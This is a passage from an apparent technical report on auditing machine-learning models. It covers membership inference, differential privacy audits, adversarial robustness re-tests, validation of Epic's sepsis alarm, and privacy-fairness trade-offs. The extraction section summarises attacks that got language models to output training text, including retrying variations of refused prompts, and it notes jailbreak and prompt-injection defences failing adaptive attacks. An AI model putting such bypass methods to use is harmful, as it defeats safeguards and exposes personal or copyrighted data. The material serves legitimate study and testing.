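Because each comparison model is trained on a random half of the data, the tester can use the same 128 models for every borrower. Training them takes little compute for a loan model but a prohibitive amount for a large language model. The tester also needs the model's score to calculate the loss directly. If the bank's interface returns only "approved" or "refused", the tester has much less information to use.

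Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) proposed essentially this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. They also objected to other researchers' use of average accuracy to score attacks.

Average accuracy can hide the people most at risk. Suppose an attack tries to tell 1,000 borrowers in the training data from 1,000 other people. It recognises ten of the borrowers with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. It gets about 1,005 of 2,000 answers right, an accuracy of 50.25%, which looks like guessing even though ten people have lost their privacy. A different attack might be right 60% of the time about everyone but never be sure of anyone. An attacker could do less with it, despite its higher accuracy. Since the EDPB's test concerns any person in the data, the ten exposed borrowers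 matter more than the average.

False positives also need to be very rare because most people are not in any given dataset. Suppose the loan model was trained on 10,000 of a city's million adults. An attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 5,000 borrowers and 9,900 other people, so about two in three of the people it flags were not in the training data. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, even if the attack finds only 10% of the borrowers, about half of the people it flags were in the training data. By the $3/n$ rule, the tester needs to try the attack on about 3,000 non-members without a single false positive to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

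### Membership inference on language models

For years it was unclear whether membership inference worked badly on language models because the models leak little or because researchers lacked the resources to run the strong version of the attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong version, training comparison models of up to a billion parameters using more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

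The attack worked, but not well. In realistic settings, when given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack scored the training text higher less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many verdicts on individual texts also flipped when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, often enough to be statistically no better than a coin toss. An auditor who reports only the overall figure would miss this instability. The result is mildly reassuring about text that appears only once among billions of others in the training data, but the models were small by current standards, and the experiment provides little evidence about a language model that a bank fine-tunes for many rounds on a few thousand customer letters.

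Outsiders have a more basic problem because they can query the finished model but can't retrain it without the disputed data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), which the EDPB cites, argues that this makes their evidence unsound. For example, an author who suspects that a company trained on her blog would need to convince a court that her attack rarely flags a model that never trained on her text, but she has no such model to test.

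The common substitute is to test the attack on texts published after the company finished collecting data. Those texts mention newer people and events, so an attack may separate them from the training texts by date and appear to detect membership. In that case, a low false positive rate on last month's news does not predict the rate on a five-year-old blog.

I see no easy way around this for text already online, but Zhang and colleagues describe a sound test for authors who plan for it before they publish.

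To show that a model was trained on her blog, an author can generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random, and keep the other 999 private. If the model was not trained on the published string, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it assigns that string the highest probability of the 1,000. The other proof accepted as sound is to make the model reproduce a long passage of her text.

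An auditor working with the developer is in a much better position than the author, because the developer can say which records it used and can train comparison models.

### Extraction of training text

A membership inference attacker already has a record and learns whether it was in the training data, while an extraction attacker gets text out of the model that they may never have seen. In the best-known case, which Lausson recalls, ChatGPT output training data in 2023 when asked to repeat the word "poem". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). The chatbot had shown little sign of this in ordinary use, so a tester who asked only ordinary questions would have passed it.

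Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested later commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried small variations of the request until one worked, then repeatedly asked for more text. They counted only long, nearly word-for-word matches with the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without this workaround. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed it, and reproduced 95.8% of a book in the most extreme case. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and stopped at about 4%.

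The experiment shows that a developer's filters and refusals can fail against a patient user, which matters for any supplier whose claim of anonymity depends on them. Its percentages can't be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also don't estimate how often a model reveals personal data, because a famous novel appears in training data many times, in copies and quotations, whereas a borrower's letter to the bank may appear once.

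Extraction is also easier to verify than membership. A model guessing at random would have a one in 100 million chance of completing a customer's random ten-digit account number correctly within 100 attempts, so a correct answer is strong evidence of extraction. A correct postcode or common surname is much weaker evidence. A wrong answer can still be a legal problem, because the EDPB counts inaccurate information about a person inferred from a model as personal data.

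### Differential privacy

Differential privacy works by adding randomness to the training. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the company would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one borrower's data had been left out of training. The term $\delta$ allows for some probability that the limit fails, and developers normally set it very low, for example at one in 100,000.

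In ordinary training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of records. The standard private method calculates each record's adjustment separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit, adds them up and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. An unusual record can then change the model only by a limited amount, and the noise hides that change. The noise also makes the model less accurate, often most for small groups.

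The definition puts a direct limit on membership inference. Take $S$ to be all the models for which an attack would answer "the diver was in the data". The probability of landing in $S$ is then the true positive rate if he was in the data and the false positive rate if he wasn't, which gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack with a false positive rate of 1% can have a true positive rate above about 2.7%, whatever the attacker knows or does. This limit applies even to attacks not yet invented, which testing cannot cover. But the protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon=8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is nearly 3,000, so for a false positive rate of 0.1% the formula gives an upper limit of 298% on the true positive rate, which rules out nothing. Known attacks usually do much worse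 than the limit allows, but a company that advertises differential privacy with $\varepsilon=8$ is relying more on the weakness of known attacks than on the proof.

### Auditing a claimed guarantee

The same inequality lets an auditor catch a false claim. Rearranged, it reads

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the developer claims an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ near zero, and an auditor's attack has a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1%. If these measured rates are close to the true ones, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so the claim is false.

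That proviso can determine the audit's result. Each trial in this kind of audit is a separate training run, because the guarantee concerns the randomness of training. With 100 runs that include the diver and 100 that don't, the auditor would see ten correct detections and one false alarm. The 95% confidence intervals put the true positive rate as low as 4.9% and the false positive rate as high as 5.4%, so the audit is inconclusive. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same observed rates, those limits become 8.2% and 1.8%. Even with these pessimistic figures, $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.5, so the claim of 1 fails.

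An unsuccessful attack does not prove that a training procedure protects privacy. If the auditor's true and false positive rates are both 1%, the formula gives $\varepsilon\ge 0$, which is true of every training procedure, including one with no protection.

Audits of this kind have exposed mistakes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined the published code for a training method whose developers claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.21. Their attack showed that the true value was at least 2.79. The code added too little noise, an error that someone reading only the accompanying paper could easily have missed.

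Thousands of training runs are out of the question for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) found a way to do with one in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, where standard methods needed hundreds. The auditor prepares many test records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After a single training run, the auditor guesses which records went in and may skip any that look doubtful. If the procedure satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$, the number of correct guesses can't tend to exceed what a biased coin would produce with a probability of heads of

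$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ this is 73%. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can reject the claim, because someone with a 73% chance of being right on each guess would do that well in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. With 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.6.

When Steinke and colleagues tried this on image classifiers with proven guarantees, they obtained useful lower limits on $\varepsilon$, but these stayed below the proven upper limits. This could be because the attack is too weak to find all the leakage or because the proof overstates how much the training procedure can leak, and the auditor can't tell which from the results. The developer also has to insert the test records before training, so an assessor who arrives after training is too late to set up the audit.

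### What the proof leaves out

A mathematical proof that a procedure protects privacy may not hold for the software that implements it. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226 from the US standards institute NIST), Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) warn that ordinary programming can break a correctly proved guarantee. For example, computers store numbers with limited precision, so some noisy results may be possible with one dataset and impossible with another. Such a result reveals which dataset the company used. The time a calculation takes can also reveal information. Near and colleagues advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own code. An assessor therefore needs to read the code and its settings as well as the proof.

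Testers also need to check which unit the guarantee protects. Suppose the loan company has twelve monthly repayment records for each borrower and trains with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per *record*. For a whole borrower, the guarantee is only $\varepsilon=12$, and $e^{12}$ is about 163,000. Both figures are correct, but a brochure that gives "$\varepsilon=1$" without the unit would badly mislead the bank.

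The guarantee also covers only the procedure it describes. If the developers chose the model's settings by trying several versions on the same borrowers, or calculated average incomes from the raw data before the private training began, the proof has to include those steps. The guarantee doesn't cover the original files, a backup on an engineer's laptop or the bank's logs of new applications. Differential privacy doesn't prevent the model from learning that divers often default and giving a lower score to a diver who was never in the data.

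One confirmed extraction of a borrower's record disproves the claim that the model is anonymous, even if every later attack fails. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work. An auditor learns more from the failure if the tester used strong comparison models and reported a low false positive rate with its margin of error, and very little if the tester ran a crude attack and reported an average accuracy of 50%.

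Lawful collection needs separate evidence. If the company collected the records illegally but the model really is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of running the model, though regulators can still act on the breach itself. If the model does retain personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to ask whether the bank checked appropriately before using it, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found an infringement. The bank would need the supplier's records to do this, such as contracts with data providers and the legal ground for each source.

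## Outside re-tests of robustness: image classifiers and a hospital alarm

Tests of robustness to attack, like tests for leakage, are only as good as the attacks the tester tries. This weakness is best documented in research on image classifiers, where outsiders have repeatedly broken published defences that had passed their developers' own tests. Robustness to changed conditions involves no attacker and needs a different kind of re-test. In one well-documented case, hundreds of American hospitals installed an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it thoroughly.

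### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The attacker tries to make the classifier give a wrong answer without visibly changing the photograph. By convention, the attacker may change each number, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

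An attacker with white-box access turns training round, leaving the parameters alone and adjusting the image to increase the loss. The one-step recipe given earlier for the loan model does this crudely. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps:

$$x_{i+1}=\operatorname{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big)$$

In each round, the attacker calculates the gradient for the current image $x_i$ and moves every number by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If this leaves a number more than 8 steps from its original value, the function Proj moves it back to the 8-step limit.

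Such small changes can work because there are thousands of them. Suppose moving any one number across its whole range would change the score for "cat" by 0.01. Moving one number by 8 steps changes the score by about 0.0003, but moving all 3,072 numbers by 8 steps, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by nearly 1, which may be enough to put "dog" ahead. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

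The tester reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right even under attack. This figure is an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack can lower it.

### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD relies on the model's gradient to find adversarial examples. Some defences make the gradient useless for this search without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack fails although the model is no safer.

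This can happen by accident. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. In a very confident model, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point. Croce and Hein showed this on a published classifier in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They divided all the classifier's internal scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and the attack that had failed began to work.

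Other developers hid the gradient on purpose. In one defence, each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only very close to the image. The developers combined this with adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples, and claimed 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives a model some robustness, so the extra defence had made the model less robust.

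This was an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks against 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but they had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering what would beat theirs.

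Another of the 13 defences was designed to detect adversarial examples. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores changed too much. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from a different class. Once they had also allowed for the noise, the defence detected none of their images. When they sent their results to the developers of all 13 defences, one team did not reply and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

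### A standard attack suite and its leaderboard

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and two experts will design it differently. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting settings, so they built AutoAttack from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not go flat when the model is overconfident. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using the gradient and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

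They ran it on 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

Running only one of the four attacks could have badly misled a tester. On one model, accuracy was 94% without any attack and 89% under the first version of PGD, but the second version reduced it to zero. On the defence that keeps only the largest values, the third attack, which uses gradients, never succeeded, while Square Attack, which does not use them, cut accuracy to 20%. When an attack that doesn't use gradients does this much better than one that does, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.

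The full AutoAttack suite left that defence with 18.5% accuracy, far above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached on a slightly different version with an attack designed for it. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers consider automatic testing mostly accurate if they restrict which models may enter. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, since they want the best known figure for each model. By restricting entry, they concede much of Tramèr's point, I think rightly, because the automatic suite works for familiar kinds of model but a defence with a new mechanism needs a person to attack it.

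*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) includes a snapshot of the leaderboard, whose main CIFAR-10 list had 98 models, the newest from 2024. The best model had an accuracy of 93.6% without an attack and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. This is real progress from 2018, when a well-known adversarially trained model was released that scored 44% in Croce and Hein's test. But an invisible change still makes the best model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right, a result at the second-lowest level of the Sichuan standard's example scale.

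The record itself deserves some caution. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the previous best model, which scored 73.71%, and added a step that blocks small variations in its internal values. The gradient is zero wherever this step blocks a variation, which they mention as a reason not to use it during training. The zero gradient is also a reason to suspect that part of the 1.57-point gain comes from hiding the gradient from attacks. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which gives some protection against this. A tester could check further by ignoring the blocking step when calculating the gradient, which has defeated similar defences.

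Defences for language models have also done worse in outside re-tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested a dozen published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions in the text a model reads. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence usually succeeded.

### Proof instead of attack

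A proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered the measured figure to 93.96%. The true figure must lie between the two, and no future attack within the same limits can bring the measured figure below 93.32%. For most models the gap is much wider.

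Randomised smoothing is a way to get such a proof for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier that copes well with noise. They make many copies of an image, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and return the most common answer. Suppose the underlying classifier answers "cat" for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, that share can fall at worst to

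$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. "Cat" remains the most common answer while this share is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64. No attack that moves the input by less than $R$ can change the answer.

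The distance here is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each number on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change a single number by nearly two-thirds of its range, or all 3,072 by about three steps out of 255. The usual CIFAR-10 attack can change each number by up to 8 steps, a distance of up to 1.74. Certifying that radius with $\sigma=0.5$ would require the classifier to give the same answer for more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

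On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. An image usually contains about 150,000 numbers, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by only a third of one step within that radius. This was a considerable advance, because nobody had certified a model on ImageNet by any other method, but it is far from security against an attacker who uses a sticker or paint.

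The certificate also doesn't cover rotation, fog, blur or bad lighting. Blur and bad lighting matter greatly in face recognition. All four change many pixel values by a large amount, even though a person still sees the same object. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes using other kinds of noise, but each certificate still covers only its own region.

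A certificate also does not mean that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) certifies the region around an adversarial example within which the smoothed classifier keeps giving the same wrong answer. The mathematics is exact, but the tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate for a particular image has a small chance of being wrong. For example, if about 920 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9.

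The international standards series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, covers both attack and proof. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The assessor first states a robustness goal, then plans and runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the system met the goal. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The assessor defines the range of inputs the proof should cover and examines properties such as stability (whether the answer stays the same across that range) and sensitivity (how much the output can vary). The series sets no general pass mark and no universal size for the permitted change, so a buyer who reads that a supplier followed ISO/IEC 24029 still needs to see the goal and the range.

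### The sepsis alarm at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use. Its sepsis model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals hoped it would warn them early, when antibiotics help most.

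The usual measure for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(R_{\text{sepsis}}>R_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's information sheet put the model at 0.76 to 0.83.

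In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from somewhere other than where the developer built the model. They used 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

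Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, because clinicians had noticed the sepsis themselves. The hospital wanted the model to catch cases that clinicians had missed, and it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

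Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before live use. It added that the model would probably have found those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The point about the 183 is fair, but the threshold argument is weaker, because the AUROC does not depend on any one threshold and the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could only have increased the 67% of cases missed.

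Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The Michigan study measured the model's accuracy, so it cannot rule out such a benefit. But an association in one hospital group does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

It is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from Michigan's patients, because the definition of sepsis and the timing of its onset also differed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of the US health authorities.

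Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, isolated the timing. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

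The signs that doctors already suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than chance. It probably learned partly from the doctors' suspicions, as recorded in these orders, and so looked accurate when its warning could no longer help much.

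The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine other hospitals. The study found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, so the patients who most needed a good alarm were often in the hospitals where it worked least well.

### The revised model

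Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, and hospitals can now tune it on data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time agreed well with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, the new model still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so it appears to have largely overcome the original's worst fault.

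Alert thresholds did not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded up to 30% of a site's sepsis cases.

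These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. All four systems were already using it, and the study's definition of sepsis required an order for a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could therefore have helped a patient meet that definition, making the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

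Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem at three hospitals near Boston, where the model ran without staff seeing its scores. The hospitals had not tuned it. Using only the highest score from the relevant period of each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 over 31,951 stays. But a nurse receives alerts hour by hour, and a patient who stays a week has many more chances to set off a false one. When the researchers judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

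Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute without changing the model, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

Wong and colleagues also judged individual scores, over a twelve-hour period, and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. Local tuning could explain the better result, but so could the different patients and calculation. The Boston study found that the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it among people over 69 than among younger people, and that nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis would have set off an alert. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could not have learned this from an overall AUROC.

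### Attackers and local patients

Running AutoAttack on the original sepsis model would not have exposed its main fault, which was late warnings. An attack searches for a small change to a blood pressure or laboratory value that stops the alarm. A model could resist every such change and still give its warning after the doctor had ordered antibiotics. To find the late warnings, the researchers needed data from real patients and a record of what staff did and when.

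Testing on local data also doesn't show how well a model resists an attacker. The Michigan records presumably contained nobody who was trying to fool the model, so even an AUROC of 1 would not have shown how easily someone could fool it. More patients would not have helped, for the same reason that random trials of the loan model miss a rare input that an attacker can search for.

Testers also need different kinds of access for the two systems. An outsider who has a classifier's parameters can attack it anywhere, and an adversarial example that works on one copy works on every identical copy. A hospital can validate an alarm without seeing its parameters, but it needs the scores, outcomes and treatment times for its own patients. Epic said in 2021 that administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs (MedCity News, 2021). This access would help someone planning an attack test,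 but Michigan could not have worked out from the formula alone how many of its patients the model would miss.

The results also go out of date for different reasons. A classifier's measured robust accuracy can drop suddenly when somebody invents a better attack, even though the model hasn't changed. A hospital alarm's validation loses its value when the patients, the doctors' habits or the software version change. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025. The good results for its successor don't show how well the original works on their wards.

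## Experiments in which improving one property harmed another

Suppose one tester finds a loan model fair and another finds that it leaks personal data. The supplier stops the leak by retraining the model with differential privacy. But the fairness test was run on the old model, and retraining may have changthe error rates. Most programmes test privacy, robustness and fairness separately, so they can miss such changes.

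### Private training and small groups

Differentially private training shrinks each record's adjustment to the model and adds noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that rare groups can lose the most accuracy as a result. In their clearest experiment, on handwritten digits, they cut the number of training images of an 8 from 5,851 to 500. A model with ordinary training recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A model with differentially private training, at an $\varepsilon$ of 6.23, recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Either step alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them.

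A model makes bigger errors on a digit it has rarely seen, so each image of that digit calls for a bigger adjustment. Early in ordinary training, the average adjustment had a size of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. A limit of 1 would cut an adjustment of 12 by over 90% and an adjustment of 3 by two-thirds. The noise then hides more of what is left for the 8s, because a random batch of 256 images contains only two or three of them but about 28 of each common digit.

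Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in two models. One classified gender and was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. The other judged the mood of tweets and was trained on 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Group size did not explain everything, since the private model trained on nature photographs did well on reptiles despite seeing relatively few of them.

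Later experiments suggest that the harm is common but not inevitable. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained models on six datasets with an $\varepsilon$ of 5. Overall accuracy fell on all six, but the accuracy gap between groups widened on only four. Whether the gap widened also depended on the performance measure. On a dataset for predicting income, the accuracy gap widened but the AUROC gap did not, while the reverse was true on a dataset for predicting employment.

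According to a claim from 2023, the harm disappears if developers tune the training settings for the private model instead of reusing those of the ordinary one. In a test on six datasets, tuning narrowed the accuracy gap on three and removed the added harm on one. Tuning also weakens privacy, because the guarantee has to cover every trial run.

Two other remedies look promising. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the hard limit on adjustments with a smoother one, which reduced the differences between groups on three datasets while keeping the same formal privacy guarantee. Developers can also start from a model that has already learned from other data. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of medical images, private training lowered the AUROC of the worst-served patient group by 17.7% when the model had first learned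 from everyday photographs, but by 5.9% when it had first learned from medical images. However, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, starting from a model trained on poorly matched data can be worse than starting from scratch.

A fairness score can also improve because the model has become useless. In the medical study, a model trained from scratch had only small gaps between groups because its AUROC was close to chance for all of them. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a bank's marketing data. Private training reduced the success of membership inference to about the level of guessing. But among people whose true outcome was favourable, accuracy fell by 40 points for those under 25 and 35 points for everyone else. Accuracy rose slightly for people whose true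 outcome was unfavourable, as it would if the model had begun to predict that outcome for nearly everyone. A model that predicts the same outcome for everyone has the same false positive and false negative rates in every group, so testers need to report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

### Robust training and membership inference

Adversarial training can make a model's training records easier to identify. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on models trained with and without it. Half of the test images came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives their best reported result for each kind of model.

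| Dataset | Attack accuracy, ordinary training | Attack accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 57.43% | 75.67% |
| Yale Face (portraits) | 55.85% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.12% | 64.49% |

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep the same answer when an attacker slightly alters an image. The model resists these changes much better on its training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model classified 96% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new images. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph and check whether the model remains confident. If it does, the photograph was probably in the training data.

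All six defences that Song and colleagues tested increased the leakage, but by different amounts. A second form of adversarial training was about as robust as the first on new CIFAR-10 images (46.5% compared with 46.6%), yet the attack on it was right only 67.1% of the time. So part of the leakage came from the training method and was not needed for robustness. These figures are average accuracies, which can hide a higher risk for some people.

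Results for other kinds of leakage are mixed. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested attribute inference on census data. Adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy in guessing a person's race from 58.6% to only 60.6%, which they treat as normal variation. In earlier model inversion tests, adversarially trained models leaked far less than predicted by a theory linking robustness to leakage. Weak attacks could explain this. The title of *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) indicates that the trade-off is more general when the attack adapts to the model.

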